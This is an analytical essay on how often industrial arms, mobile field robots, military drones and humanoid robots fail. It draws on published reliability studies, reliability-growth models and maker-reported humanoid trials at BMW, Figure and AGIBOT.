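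The first industrial robots, the Unimates, averaged about 500 hours between failures and took about eight hours to repair, according to *The Review of Reliability Factors Related to Industrial Robots* (2020). That gave them an availability of about 98%. *A report on robot reliability and safety in Canada* (Dhillon, 2000) found similar failure rates among the users it surveyed. Their most common mean time between failures was 500 to 1,000 hours, and most repairs took one to four hours. The users named software failures, human error and circuit boards as major causes, so these figures include much more than mechanical failures. Only about half of the companies kept reliability records.

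Toyota's robots did much better. *The robot reliability design and improvement method* (Sakai and Amasaka, 2007) describes how the company analysed the ages at which its robots developed defects, then used the results to screen components and improve designs. *The Review of Reliability Factors* puts the resulting MTBF at about 30,000 hours. If the Unimate figure dates from about 1974, when the robotics pioneer Joseph Engelberger summarised three million hours of work by Unimates, MTBF rose 60-fold in 33 years, or tenfold roughly every 19 years. That is about half the pace Brooks proposes. The comparison is crude because it sets a whole early generation of robots against those of one very careful user.

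Makers now quote even higher figures. Formic's *when automation fails is the robot to blame* gives 40,000 to 100,000 hours for arms from the Japanese maker FANUC. KUKA's *Sustainably cost-efficient* (2021) claims 400,000 hours for the whole arm of one model range, though the same page calls for an oil change every 20,000 hours.

Such figures have to come from many robots observed briefly, from accelerated tests or from calculation. Bai, Li and colleagues (2020) describe one such calculation in *Fault data screening and failure rate prediction framework-based bathtub curve on industrial robots*. They fit a bathtub curve to the fault records of an existing robot, then apply correction factors for whatever differs in the new one. KUKA does not say which method it used.

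Maintenance records from car plants give lower figures. *Case Study on Reliability of Automotive Painting Shop Robots* (2015) used seven years of records and found that a robot's chance of running 10,000 hours without a failure ranged from 15% to 62%. The analysis assumes a constant failure rate, so those chances correspond to MTBFs of about 5,300 and 21,000 hours. *Study on robots failures in automotive painting line* reports a lowest MTBF of 5,280 hours and identifies servo motors as the main cause of failure. In Fudzin and Majid (2015), *Reliability and availability analysis for robot subsystem in automotive assembly plant*, the worst robot had a 38% chance of lasting 5,000 hours, which works out to an MTBF of about 5,200 hours. These three lowest MTBFs are so close that they probably describe the same robot, so they should count as one piece of evidence.

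The worst robot in Fudzin and Majid's records was still available 99.41% of the time. If it was the one with an MTBF of 5,280 hours, each failure took it out of service for about 31 hours. Lee's imagined robot wore out an elbow motor in a week, whereas this one would have run day and night for 31 weeks between failures. For a fleet, the various figures mean the following:

| Robots | MTBF in hours | Failures per year among 1,000 robots running continuously |
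|---|---|---|
| Unimates | 500 | 17,500 |
| Canadian users' robots, 2000 | 500–1,000 | 8,800–17,500 |
| Malaysian paint robots, 2015 | 5,300–21,000 | 420–1,650 |
| Toyota's robots, 2007 | about 30,000 | 290 |
| FANUC's specifications | 40,000–100,000 | 90–220 |
| KUKA's claim | 400,000 | 22 |

Reliability in the plant records is between 2 and 19 times worse than in FANUC's specifications. Some of that gap may come from age, hard use or a broader definition of failure. Even so, a fleet planner who relied on a manufacturer's specification could stock far too few spare motors.

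Arms also need planned maintenance. ABB's *Data-based robot maintenance* describes the conventional schedule as a service every year or every 20,000 operating hours, however hard the robot has worked. About once a year, someone must also replace the battery that preserves the arm's record of its joint positions. If the battery dies first, the arm must be recalibrated before it can work again. *The Review of Reliability Factors* puts the life of a typical arm at 10 to 15 years, after which worn gears and bearings make it inaccurate, though owners can have it refurbished.

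### Why the cell stops every hour and a half

The numbers for whole cells are very different. In The Robot Report, Sickler reports that the average cell is available 88% of the time and runs for 87 minutes between stops. The average stop must then last

87 × 0.12 / 0.88 ≈ 12 minutes

A cell running around the clock would stop about 15 times a day. If its arm had a mean time between failures of 40,000 hours, the cell would stop about 28,000 times for each arm failure.

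According to Sickler, about 80% of the stops don't involve the robot, and staff fix 75% of those within 12 minutes. Typical causes are conveyors, faulty sensors and paint guns. Of the problems that involve the robot, a quarter are broken parts such as gears and bearings. Another 45% are position errors, which happen, for example, when something bumps the equipment or the robot hits an object left in its way. The rest are program faults, sensor faults and miscellaneous problems.

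Multiplying these percentages gives the time lost to broken robot parts:

0.12 × 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.006, or 0.6% of total time

So an arm that never broke would raise the cell's availability only from 88% to 88.6%, while halving the time lost to problems outside the robot would raise it to about 93%.

The multiplication works only if the percentages are shares of lost time, but Sickler's wording could also mean shares of stops. If they were shares of stops, one stop in 20 would involve a broken robot part, and a part would break every 29 hours of running. The Unimates ran 17 times as long between failures, so shares of lost time are much more plausible. In that case, 0.6% could mean a three-hour repair every 500 hours or a 31-hour repair every 5,200 hours. The second combination is close to that of the worst Malaysian robot.

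The origin of the figures is also unclear. Sickler attributes the 88% and the 87 minutes to research in the *International Journal of Performability Engineering*, but gives no title, date or counting rule. He attributes the causes of stops to data from more than 400 factories. Formic cites the journal "and a survey of 400 factory owners" for the 80% figure, which suggests that the article may draw on two separate studies. Whether a figure comes from a log or a survey matters because owners have to estimate the number of jams, which a log can record in full.

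Both companies had a commercial interest in these figures. Sickler was president of Tend.ai, whose software monitors robot cells, and frequent stops gave factories a reason to buy it. Formic uses the same 80% figure to reassure first-time buyers that the robot is rarely the least reliable part of the cell. The 87-minute figure is better read as a sign that cells can stop many times a day than as a measured average for the world's factories.

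### What goes wrong

Most mechanical faults in a robot arm occur in the joints. Each joint has a motor and a reducer, a gearbox that turns the motor's fast rotation into slow, strong movement. inrobots.shop's *industrial robot repair guide* lists reducers that seize or develop play, and worn bearings and gears. The electrical faults it lists include damaged controller boards, failed servo drives (which power the motors), broken cables, and lost signals from encoders (the sensors that measure how far each joint has turned).

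The least reliable components around the arm are grippers, tools, sensors and wiring, according to *The Review of Reliability Factors*. Engineers often design these for a single job, so they haven't been refined for as long as a standard arm. They are easier to fix, however. A factory's own repair department can usually repair a gripper, while a failure in a critical part of the arm may mean waiting days for the manufacturer's technicians.

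More recent field data show a similar pattern. Alaka, Mpofu and colleagues (2025), in *Developing reliability centered maintenance in automotive robotic welding machines*, studied a spot-welding cell at a South African car-parts supplier. It was available 70–72% of the time, against a target of 97%. The maintenance staff logged 460 faults between 2020 and 2022:

| Fault | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
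| Water | 95 | 21% |
| Tip dressing (reshaping worn welding electrodes) | 80 | 17% |
| Clamps | 60 | 13% |
| Light curtain (a safety barrier of light beams) | 60 | 13% |
| Weak, incomplete or misplaced welds | 60 | 13% |
| Robot stuck | 50 | 11% |
| Part sensors | 35 | 8% |
| Part stuck | 20 | 4% |

The robot accounts for 11% of the faults, or somewhat more counting welds that went wrong because of its settings. Many of the other causes are mundane. For example, weld spatter builds up on the pins that position a part, and the finished part then sticks to the fixture.

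The list is better evidence of what goes wrong than of how often. It records about three faults a week, whereas Sickler's figures imply 15 stops a day. Staff entered the faults by hand, so they may well have left out brief stops. The paper's downtime records also add up to only about 77 hours over three years, far less than the 28–30% of the time that the cell was unavailable. One supplier's cell also can't represent the industry.

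Larger car companies have better data but publish little of it. *Geometric Attractor Monitoring* (2026) draws on a car manufacturer's fleet of about 5,000 robots, followed for up to three years, but analyses only 21 of them. Five of the 21 had mechanical failures. That proportion can't be used as the fleet's failure rate, because the sample had to include some broken robots to test a way of spotting failures in advance.

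Independent records are even harder to find for collaborative robots, which are arms designed to work near people without a fence. FANUC promises that the motors, reducers, sensors, cables and grease in its CRX model will need no maintenance for eight years. It bases this on accelerated life tests, which wear parts out faster than normal use would. These tests can reveal a weak reducer, but they don't measure how often a gripper drops a part or a passing worker bumps the arm.

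The recent evidence is limited, but none of it suggests that the arm has become the main cause of stops or that the equipment around it has become as reliable as the arm.

### Who gets the cell running again

Many stops are short because someone is nearby, which matters a great deal for the industrial explosion. If a cell that runs for 87 minutes on average before stopping had no attendant during an eight-hour night shift, it would work on average for less than an hour and a half and then stand still for the rest of the night. If help came but took half an hour longer than it does now, availability would fall from 88% to 67%.

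The labour is modest by comparison. Fifteen stops of 12 minutes add up to about three hours a day per cell. One attendant on duty at all times could therefore look after at most eight cells, and fewer in practice because stops would sometimes overlap. Some of the 12 minutes may be spent waiting for the attendant, so the hands-on work may be less than three hours.

AI could take over some of this work without hands. A guide from the vendor Fabrico tells technicians to write down the controller's fault code before clearing anything and never to guess its meaning, since FANUC, ABB, KUKA and Yaskawa all number their faults differently. Software can easily look up codes and check the alarm history for a recurring fault. Better control could also prevent some position errors, for instance by having the robot look for a part that has shifted instead of reaching for where it should be.

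A factory without people could also omit some of the equipment that fails. Light curtains, which stop a robot when a person reaches into its space, caused 13% of the faults in the South African cell. Operators caused some of that cell's other problems by loading the wrong part or putting it in the wrong way round, though a robot doing the loading would also make mistakes.

Water faults, jammed clamps and broken sensor pins still need a person or machine that can reach into the cell and fix them. The record of industrial arms counts against Lee's claim that robots break too often, at least for robots that stay in one place and have had decades of refinement. It better supports his view that machines will do most of a job while people handle the rest, because these cells need attention several times a shift. A robot that took over the attendant's work would have to move from cell to cell and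 handle a different problem each time, which a bolted-down arm never has to do.

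## How often mobile robots fail outside controlled cells, and how fast that improves

Robots that move between work cells, or work in mines or on building sites, have to cope with surroundings that nobody has arranged for them. Jennifer Carlson and Robin Murphy of the University of South Florida published some of the first systematic failure records for such machines between 2003 and 2005. The robots they studied failed hundreds of times as often as robot arms in car plants. Some newer mobile robots run for weeks without expert help, though they still get stuck and need someone to free them much more often than they need repairs. The best evidence on how quickly failure rates fall comes from military drones, which the Pentagon tracked through successive models.

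### Rescue and military robots

*Reliability analysis of mobile robots* (Carlson and Murphy, 2003) followed 13 robots of seven models for two years. The robots averaged 8 hours between failures and were available less than half the time. Among the field robots, the platform (the vehicle itself) caused 42% of the failures and the control system 29%. The field conditions were not extreme, since a field robot by Carlson's definition, as summarised in *It ain't heavy, it's my robot* (Nutter, 2017), has to cope with rough ground, dirt and dust, but generally not with rain or snow.

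A robot with an MTBF of 8 hours and a constant failure rate would complete 37% of eight-hour shifts without failing. Running day and night, it would fail about 1,100 times a year, while the worst of the Malaysian paint robots, with one failure every 5,200 hours, would fail less than twice.

Carlson, Murphy and Nelson (2004), in *Follow-up analysis of mobile robot failures*, extended the records to 15 robots and three years. The MTBF rose to 24 hours, but availability rose only to 54%, which implies about 20 hours out of service per failure under the simple availability formula. If availability was just under 50% before, the earlier downtime was a little over 8 hours per failure, so the robots may have failed less often but taken longer to return to work. Carlson and colleagues warn that times between failures and repair times varied so widely that the averages are poor predictors.

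Some of the delay came from where the repairs took place. *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field* (Carlson, 2004) reports that people could fix two-thirds of the failures from two earlier studies on the spot. The rest presumably had to wait for a workshop. In another study, 94% of failures halted the robot's task until someone repaired it.

*How UGVs physically fail in the field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005), the widest survey, combines ten studies of 15 models of unmanned ground vehicle. One study covers the search of the World Trade Center ruins, another the 13 robots from 2003, and the other eight are army field tests. The mean time between failures ranged from 6 to 20 hours, partly because the studies defined failure differently. The main source of failure also varied. In one study, half of the failures were in the effectors, the parts that act on the surroundings, such as tracks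 and grippers. In another, 54% were in the control system.

Rough ground damages robots in ways that a factory floor does not. A bolted-down arm repeats movements whose loads its designers know, but a tracked robot picks up mud and grit that jam its tracks and wear its drive. Impacts loosen connectors, and exposed cables snag. Carlson and Murphy found that designers had often built robots for too narrow a range of conditions.

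Radio links also caused failures, because people drove most of these robots remotely. A robot that went out of range or could not send back enough video was useless even if every part worked. AI running on the robot would remove much of the dependence on radio, so the old failure rates probably overstate how often autonomous robots would fail.

By 2010, ground robots had not clearly become more reliable. *A New Breed of Robot Emerges* (Tilbury and Ulsoy, 2010) reports that designers were aiming for a mean time between failures of 100 hours, but most robots achieved about 20 hours or less. The American army had over 8,000 ground robots deployed. If each had run for an hour a day, about as long as a portable robot's battery lasted, and failed once every 20 hours, the army would have had about 400 failures a day. Tilbury and Ulsoy relied partly on Carlson and Murphy's studies, but staff at an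 army repair facility told them much the same.

Outdoor robots can be more reliable than this. Stancliff and colleagues contrast them with NASA's planetary rovers, which are very reliable and very expensive. One rover, Opportunity, operated on Mars for over ten years with nobody there to repair it. An industrial explosion would need millions of robots with closer to that level of reliability, at a price factories could afford.

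### Stuck more often than broken

Indoor research robots have run for much longer. In the European STRANDS project, wheeled robots patrolled offices and guided visitors in a care home. Hawes, Burbridge and colleagues measured how long each robot ran before it had a failure it could not recover from or needed unplanned expert help (*The STRANDS Project*, 2016).

The project's robots averaged about 28 hours per run over 36 runs in 2014, and most runs ended because the project's software crashed or froze. The team then made the software restart crashed components automatically and tested it more thoroughly. The seven runs in 2015 averaged about nine days, and the longest lasted 28 days, until the motors stopped responding to commands. Two of the seven ended because of bugs in the project's own software, four because of other hardware or software faults, and one because a decorator switched the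 robot off.

The guide robot in *Sobi* (Stuede, Westermann and colleagues, 2021) also used software that restores failed components. It patrolled 66.6 km indoors during a 16-day deployment and charged itself between patrols.

The 28-day run by a STRANDS robot included human help. Whenever a STRANDS robot's bumper touched something, a safety cut-off stopped it from driving, and it had to ask people nearby to push it clear. People freed robots this way 177 times in the 2015 deployments, or about once every 8.5 hours over a total of about 1,500 hours, including nights on the charger. The robots also tried 263 times to free themselves from carpet by driving harder, and succeeded 16 times. They performed tasks for just over half of the time they were allowed to.

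Forests are harder for mobile robots. *Building Forest Inventories with Autonomous Legged Robots* (2025) describes 16 missions to measure trees in Finland, Britain and Switzerland with ANYmal, a four-legged robot. A safety operator walked behind it with a remote control and intervened 67 times in a total of 2.8 hours, or about once every two and a half minutes. Three missions needed no intervention.

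Most interventions lasted less than 20 seconds, and the robot controlled itself for over 90% of the time. The operator usually stepped in because the robot couldn't find a way forward. In Finland, the robot sank up to its body in a bog, and in Switzerland, dense undergrowth tripped it while a person was steering. Weak WiFi also made it hard to monitor the robot until the team set up a separate radio network. These problems required human help but no spare parts. Under three hours of walking is far too little to estimate how often the robot breaks.

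The interventions took less than a tenth of one person's time, but that person had to follow the robot throughout. This is worse than with robot cells, where one attendant can look after several.

Some operators publish figures that are hard to convert into a failure rate. *CostNav* (2025), a benchmark for the costs of robot navigation, cites a delivery-robot company's estimate that its robots can navigate over 80% of their environment autonomously. The estimate does not show how many times an hour a person has to help with the rest.

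More recent data come from robots that handle objects but do not travel. *Learning from Fleet Experience*, published in October 2026, reports that a fleet of 96 robots practising tasks such as packing phones had a local fault every 22 minutes on average. That is one fault every 35 hours per robot, not much better than the 24 hours that Carlson and colleagues found in 2004. Faults took up only 1.3% of robot time, an average of about 27 minutes per fault. Software restarted failed robot programs while the rest of the fleet kept working, and operators were present to reset the objects between attempts.

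| Robots | What counts | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rescue and military robots, 2003–2005 | Failures | 6–24 hours |
| STRANDS robots, 2015 | Events that ended a run | 214 hours |
| STRANDS robots, 2015 | Pushes from bystanders after contact | 8.5 hours |
| ANYmal in forests, 2023–2024 | Operator interventions | 2.5 minutes |
| 96 robots handling objects, 2026 | Local faults | 35 hours |

None of these intervals should be applied to warehouse robots, robotaxis or self-driving mining trucks, because those machines work on prepared or mapped routes and their owners can afford professional maintenance.

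### How reliability grows with use

Engineers can estimate how much a machine will improve as it accumulates operating hours. In 1964, J. T. Duane divided the total operating hours of several kinds of equipment by their total failures and plotted the result against the hours on logarithmic scales. The points lay close to a straight line. The equipment included hydro-mechanical devices, aircraft generators and a jet engine, according to a reliability manual from Britain's Safety and Reliability Society. Many engineers have since found the same pattern in other equipment, according to NIST.

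The line describes a period in which engineers keep finding the causes of failures and removing them. The expected number of failures in the first T hours is then

N(T) = a × T^(1 − β)

Here a is a constant for the equipment, and β is the growth slope, which measures how quickly it improves. The MTBF at that point is

MTBF(T) = T^β / (a × (1 − β))

so it rises in proportion to T^β. With a slope of 0.4, ten times the hours gives 10^0.4, or about 2.5 times the MTBF. NIST's *Power law (Duane) model* puts typical slopes in industry at 0.3 to 0.6. A widely used statistical version, the Crow-AMSAA model, lets engineers test whether an apparent improvement could be due to chance, which Duane's version does not, as ReliaSoft's *Crow-AMSAA (NHPP)* explains.

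Suppose a fleet has an MTBF of 20 hours, like the better rescue robots, after its first 10,000 hours of operation. With a slope of 0.4, it would improve as follows:

| Total fleet hours | MTBF in hours |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20 |
| 100,000 | 50 |
| 1 million | 126 |
| 10 million | 317 |
| 177 million | 1,000 |

About 20,000 robots running continuously would log 177 million hours in a year. A fleet would need roughly 10 billion hours of operation to reach 5,000 hours between failures, which is close to the figure for the worst paint robot. A million robots would log that much in a little over a year. Large fleets could therefore improve very quickly, provided that engineers or AI could investigate failures at the same pace and apply each fix to every robot.

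In the same model, if the fleet doubles every year during an industrial explosion, its total hours eventually double every year too, and the MTBF rises by 32% a year. A tenfold improvement then takes a little over eight years, close to the ten years Brooks expects for each additional nine. It takes five and a half years with a slope of 0.6 and eleven with a slope of 0.3. Brooks could therefore be right about the pace of improvement even if the stock of robots doubled every year. The total number of failures would still grow by about half each year, because the fleet would grow faster than its reliability.

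### Military drones as a test

The Pentagon's *UAV Roadmap* (2002) summarises what it calls the first comprehensive study of the reliability of American military drones. The study compares early and later versions of three remotely piloted aircraft. A failure here means a technical, operational or human error that made the crew cancel or abort a mission. A serious accident is one that destroyed the aircraft, killed someone or caused over $1 million in damage.

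| Drone | MTBF in hours | Availability | Serious accidents per 100,000 flight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predator | 32 → 55 | 40% → 93% | 43 → 31 |
| Pioneer | 9 → 29 | 74% → 78% | 363 → 139 |
| Hunter | 4 → 11 | unknown → 98% | 255 → 16 |

All three improved, but the Predator improved more slowly than the worked example would suggest. Its accident rates imply that the early model flew only about a twelfth of the fleet's hours, though rounding makes this very approximate. With that estimate, the Predator's rise in MTBF corresponds to a growth slope of about 0.2. The STRANDS robots improved much faster between 2014 and 2015, with a slope of about 0.8, but that figure is based on only seven runs in the second year. Much of their gain came from software changes, which a team can make on every robot without replacing parts.

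The Hunter became more reliable because the army and the manufacturer investigated why it failed. After three crashes within three weeks in 1995, they analysed how each critical subsystem could fail. They traced the crashes to servo actuators, the small motors that move an aircraft's control surfaces, and raised the actuators' mean time between failures (MTBF) from 7,800 to 57,300 hours. The MTBF of the whole Hunter system rose from four to eight hours within two years and later passed 11. The system still failed about 5,000 times as often as one of its improved actuators, because many other components could also stop a mission.

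The Predator's availability, by contrast, seems to have risen more because aircraft returned to service faster than because they failed less often. Under the simple formula, its figures imply about 48 hours out of service per failure early on and about 4 hours later. The shorter repair time alone would have raised availability to 89%, compared with 53% from the improvement in MTBF alone. These repair times are rough because the roadmap measures MTBF in flight hours and availability as readiness when a mission is due.

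The failure figures don't include weather. Of 315 missions planned for the early Predator in 1996 and 1997, weather and technical problems together kept about 60% on the ground, and technical failures accounted for only 12%. Robots that work outdoors could lose similar amounts of time to ice or flooding without it affecting their MTBF.

The roadmap also found that the military's failure reports were inconsistent and sometimes inaccurate or incomplete, so the direction of the changes is more trustworthy than the exact numbers.

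### What limits the growth

NIST notes that once improvement work ends, the mean time between failures stays at its last value, however many more hours the machines run. While the work continues, each further gain takes longer because the remaining failures are rarer. *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing*, a NASA paper, describes this pattern as diminishing returns. For example, a fleet of 1,000 robots running continuously would take over a year, on average, to reveal a fault that occurs once in 10 million operating hours.

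The line on Duane's plot can also keep rising after a robot has stopped improving. Say a robot fails 20 times in its first 100 hours, engineers fix the causes, and from then on it fails every 50 hours. Total hours divided by total failures is 5 after 100 hours, 26 after 1,000 and 46 after 10,000. Another NASA paper, *A Misperception in Reliability Growth Modelling*, criticises the model for assuming that growth continues throughout a test, when it more often stops. *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing* instead fits a standard set of 56 failures with a short burst of early failures followed by a constant rate. Extending Duane's line to a future fleet of millions could therefore overestimate its reliability considerably.

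Redesigns set back part of this improvement. The later Predator had a turbocharged engine to make it faster, and a new propeller to match. Its propulsion failures rose from about 7 to nearly 10 per 1,000 flight hours, while all other failures fell from about 24 to 9. Propulsion's share of failures therefore rose from 23% to 53%. The early figure rests on only about 14 propulsion failures, so the increase in their rate could be chance, but propulsion clearly did not improve along with the rest of the aircraft. Robot makers who change motors, hands or batteries every year to lower costs are likely to see similar setbacks.

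A new design can still benefit from what engineers learned on the old one. The Predator's larger successor, the Reaper, had backups for its flight controls and actuators with an MTBF of 2,000 hours, compared with 150 on the Predator. Its designers aimed for one failure in 100,000 flight hours. According to StrategyPage's *Attrition* (2010), the loss rate in its third year of service was 16.4 per 100,000 hours. That was well below the early Predator's rate of serious accidents but far above the target.

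Peck's *Pentagon unhappy about drone aircraft reliability* attributes rising drone accident rates to rushed deployments. The *UAV Roadmap* estimates that a design change can cost 1,000 times as much in early production as during design, and 10,000 times as much in full production. An industrial explosion would put designs into full production quickly, so flaws found late would be expensive to fix. But if the stock of robots doubles every year, new robots alone would bring a corrected design to half of the fleet within a year.

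Fast growth would also speed up learning. The Predator fleet took about eight years to log its first 50,000 flight hours. By the time it passed 500,000, it was flying nearly 20,000 hours a month, according to Shephard Media's *US Air Force Predators achieve 500,000 Flight Hours*. At that rate, it could log another 50,000 hours in under three months.

Experience improves reliability less when the work changes. The forest robot's developers improved its software and sensors between May 2023 and June 2024, yet the average time between interventions fell from 157 seconds in Finland to 97 in an English wood with summer undergrowth half a metre tall. A month later, it rose to 273 seconds in a Swiss forest with less undergrowth. The differences between sites were large enough to hide any improvement in the robot.

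The 96 robots that packed phones show that AI can reduce failures quickly, but sometimes only within a narrow task. The robots pooled recordings of their attempts, and the training software used the failures to choose which successful movements to practise. The share of successful attempts rose from 79.2% to 98.3%, or from 25 failures in 120 trials to 2. Larger fleets generally learned more in the same time per robot. The training improved how the robots handled phones but did nothing for worn gears or cables. The researchers trained the robots separately for each of their five tasks, starting each time with human demonstrations and corrections. Robots that build other robots would have to learn many more tasks, and their performance at packing phones may reveal little about how they will fail when replacing a motor.

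## What humanoid robots' long work trials show

Forethought's payback estimate is for a humanoid robot, and Lee's doubts are mainly about humanoids. Makers have recently run humanoids on customers' production lines or on livestreams for long enough to provide some evidence about breakdowns, and the trials are getting longer. The Shanghai company AGIBOT livestreamed three hours of factory work in July 2025, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai-made robots become full-time factory workers* (2025). Less than a year later, the American company Figure kept robots sorting packages for about 200 hours. The results come from the makers and their customers, not from independent tests, and most count completed tasks rather than breakdowns.

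### Eleven months in a BMW plant

Figure's second-generation humanoid, Figure 02, loaded sheet metal at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. In each cycle it moved three parts from racks or bins to a fixture, placing them to within 5 millimetres, and ordinary industrial arms then welded them. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports more than 1,250 hours of running time and 90,000 parts over an 11-month deployment, with ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday. Figure does not give the number of robots, but probably only one worked at a time, since 1,250 hours is 25 weeks of such shifts, which fits the "six months of daily runtime" it mentions.

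Figure set three targets: a cycle of 84 seconds, all three parts placed correctly in more than 99% of cycles, and no interventions. It published no results for any of them, but the totals allow a rough check on cycle time. At three parts per cycle, loading 90,000 parts takes 30,000 cycles, or 700 hours at 84 seconds each. The robots ran for 1,250 hours, or about 150 seconds per cycle. The other 550 hours could have gone on waiting for the line, slow early cycles, tests or stops.

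A robot that met the 99% target could still misplace parts about four times in a ten-hour shift, so it would have to correct its own mistakes to avoid human intervention. Figure says "every intervention logged" at BMW helped shape its next robot, so people evidently stepped in there.

The company reports "minimal hardware failures" without giving a number. The forearm failed most often. It packed three joints into a tight space that was hard to cool, and its circuit board passed signals between the main computer and the wrist motors through cables that moved with the arm. In the next model, Figure 03, the company removed the board and the moving cables, and each wrist motor's controller now communicates directly with the main computer. Agility's engineers traced a similar fault to a flexing circuit board and a loose cable in the leg. In both cases, the weak point was a connection that moved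 constantly, and engineers can often design out such weak points once they find them.

These robots will provide no data on long-term wear. Figure has since retired the Figure 02 fleet and had most of it melted down in a Finnish foundry because the custom parts took too long to dismantle, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Un robot humanoïde parcourt 1,2 million de pas lors d'un test d'endurance* (2026).

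### What 200 hours without a failure prove

In May 2026, Figure 03 robots at a conveyor belt found the barcode on each package and turned the package so that the barcode faced down. Human Progress' *Humanoid robots process 250k packages without failure* recounts that Figure had planned an eight-hour run in response to a challenge from the automation veteran Scott Walter. Nothing broke, so the company kept extending the run. The robots handled 249,560 packages in 200 hours, and Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, said there were no failures, according to heise online's *Figure AI demonstrates robot in 200-hour work deployment*. Figure had said it would continue until a robot physically broke, according to OODAloop's *Figure AI's humanoid robots sort 88000 packages in 72 hours*, but it seems to have stopped before that happened.

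Three robots took turns sorting packages. When one ran low on charge, another replaced it and the first went to a wireless charger. Over the whole run, they averaged one package every 2.9 seconds. TechRepublic's *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo* reports 28,000 packages after 24 hours, which is almost the same pace. One robot can manage about that pace alone, so the run contained about 200 robot-hours of work, not 600.

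At a constant failure rate, a robot has only a 5% chance of running for three times its MTBF without a failure. After T robot-hours with no failures, then, the lowest MTBF that remains plausible at 95% confidence is

MTBF ≥ T / 3

A 200-hour run without a failure puts the lower limit on the average time between failures at 67 hours, though the true figure could be far higher. The run is long enough to rule out the 6 to 24 hours between failures that Carlson and Murphy found for rescue and military robots, but not the failure rate of Lee's robot with the bad elbow. A robot that fails every 168 hours on average would still have a 30% chance of completing 200 hours without a failure, compared with 82% for one that fails every 1,000 hours. Figure's redesigned forearm also remains largely untested, because Figure 03 would have a 45% chance of completing the run without a failure even if it averaged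 only 250 hours between failures.

It would take about 500 failure-free hours to show that humanoids fail less than once a week. To show a mean time between failures of 10,000 hours, it would take 30,000 failure-free hours, or 150 runs like Figure's. A fleet could log those hours quickly. In April 2026, AGIBOT planned to have 100 robots deployed by the third quarter. If each worked 66 hours a week, they would reach 30,000 hours in under five weeks. But each robot would have worked for only 300 hours, so the test would not show how robots wear in their second year.

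The same limitation applies to Figure's run. Three robots took turns working at the conveyor for 200 hours. If they shared the work equally, each worked about 67 hours in total, or eight hours a day. The run therefore doesn't show that any one robot can work the 8,000 hours a year in Binder's growth model.

The robots still had to survive all 200 hours, so extending the run because it was going well doesn't weaken the result. A greater concern is that makers can leave failed trials unreported. Livestreaming reduces this problem because viewers would have seen a robot collapse, but it doesn't show them the rehearsals.

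Robots also made mistakes that were not counted as failures, such as dropping packages or putting them down incorrectly. In a real warehouse, someone would have to pick up the dropped packages. The roboticist Ayanna Howard, quoted in Humanoid Guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream*, saw barcodes facing the wrong way and a package knocked off the belt. She was impressed by how long the robots ran but thought they still looked like a "science project", partly because they did only one small part of package sorting.

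In October, a Figure 03 walked 348 miles on a treadmill in nine days, taking 1.2 million steps. Figure 02 took about as many steps in its entire BMW deployment, so the test fitted months' worth of steps into nine days. Adcock said the aim was to push the machine until it broke and expose faults that short demonstrations miss. The robot carried nothing, met no obstacles and was attached to a power cable. Le Fil Robotique adds that Figure didn't disclose whether one robot walked for all nine days or whether anyone stopped it for maintenance. Without that information, the one-third rule can't be applied.

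### AGIBOT's tablet line

AGIBOT's G2 humanoids work on a commercial production line in Nanchang, moving tablet computers from a conveyor into testing machines for Longcheer, a manufacturer whose clients include Samsung and Lenovo. They started on a secondary line in December 2025 and joined the main line in March 2026.

AGIBOT (2026), in an April press release, reports more than 140 hours of cumulative operation with "downtime loss below 4%". This is the closest any of these makers has come to publishing an availability figure. It implies availability of at least 96%, or at most 5.6 hours lost per 140. The lost time could have been one long repair or as many as 168 two-minute stops, and the release does not specify whether downtime includes charging or waiting for other equipment. The Financial Daily reported that an eight-hour livestream in the same month had "no major failure", which does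 not rule out minor ones.

The longest trial came in June. AGIBOT (2026) reports that over six days its robots worked for more than 64 hours, completed 64,828 tasks, helped produce 17,625 tablets and succeeded 99.99% of the time. The line ran from 8 a.m. to 7 p.m., or 66 hours over six days, so the 64 hours seem to be the line's working time rather than the robots' combined hours.

AGIBOT does not say how many robots took part. In April, a robot took 19 to 20 seconds per operation and handled up to 310 tablets an hour, so some operations may have involved two tablets. At those rates, the June total would have taken about 350 robot-hours if a "task" means an operation, or about 210 if it means handling one tablet, so three to six robots were probably working at any one time.

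A person had to intervene in at least one stop. *China's AgiBot Ships 15,000th Humanoid Robot as Factory Livestream Test Concludes* (Zhang, 2026) reports that one robot lost communication with the test equipment early in the livestream, and two tablets ended up stacked together. The robot reported the fault, moved to another station and was working again about two minutes later. AGIBOT's summary doesn't mention the incident, so there may have been others.

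If the robots stopped only a few times, the result is good. A robot cell that stopped as often as those in Sickler's figures would have stopped about 40 times in 64 hours. The comparison is loose, because Sickler's figures include faults in conveyors and other equipment, and AGIBOT had a strong incentive to publicise only what its robots did well. The robots also had 13 hours off every night, when people could have charged and serviced them. Forethought assumes that robots would work day and night, which would leave no such break.

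To get this far, a joint team from the two companies found and fixed about 60 problems between December and June, or roughly two a week. Some robots collided because sensors were misread, and some commands were lost because communication protocols didn't match. AGIBOT's Yao Maoqing said the company had expected the factory to be easy. Fixing faults in this way produces the kind of reliability growth that Duane described, but here it depended on engineers who knew the robots well. Longcheer's Li Long describes matching human speed with very high reliability as "the key problem we still need to solve". Engineers also have to train the robots further for every new task, so a factory that often changes its products could keep introducing new faults.

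### Robots that worked but could not do the job

A robot can be in perfect working order and still be useless. AGIBOT tested six G2 robots in a Shanghai convenience store for 24 hours on 2 and 3 November 2026. Each had its own job. 新智元's *全网200万人爆笑围观，6个机器人熬夜极限pk，4台卷王成功上岸* (2026), an account by Chinese journalists who followed the whole livestream, breaks down the 1,730 tasks they completed:

| Task | Number |
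|---|---|
| Greeting customers | 683 |
| Fetching and handing over goods | 369 |
| Checking and restocking shelves | 277 |
| Making coffee | 147 |
| Cleaning tables | 128 |
| Serving breakfast | 126 |

AGIBOT assessed each robot on its time on duty, how many services it provided, how it coped with the four shifts and what customers thought of it. Four passed and two failed. TechSpot's *Six humanoid robots worked a 24-hour shift at a convenience store* (2026) reports that the shelf-checking robot noticed gaps too slowly to keep up with sales. The cleaning robot threw away a customer's food and later, during the night shift, came across a full rubbish bin, left its route and wandered out of the store.

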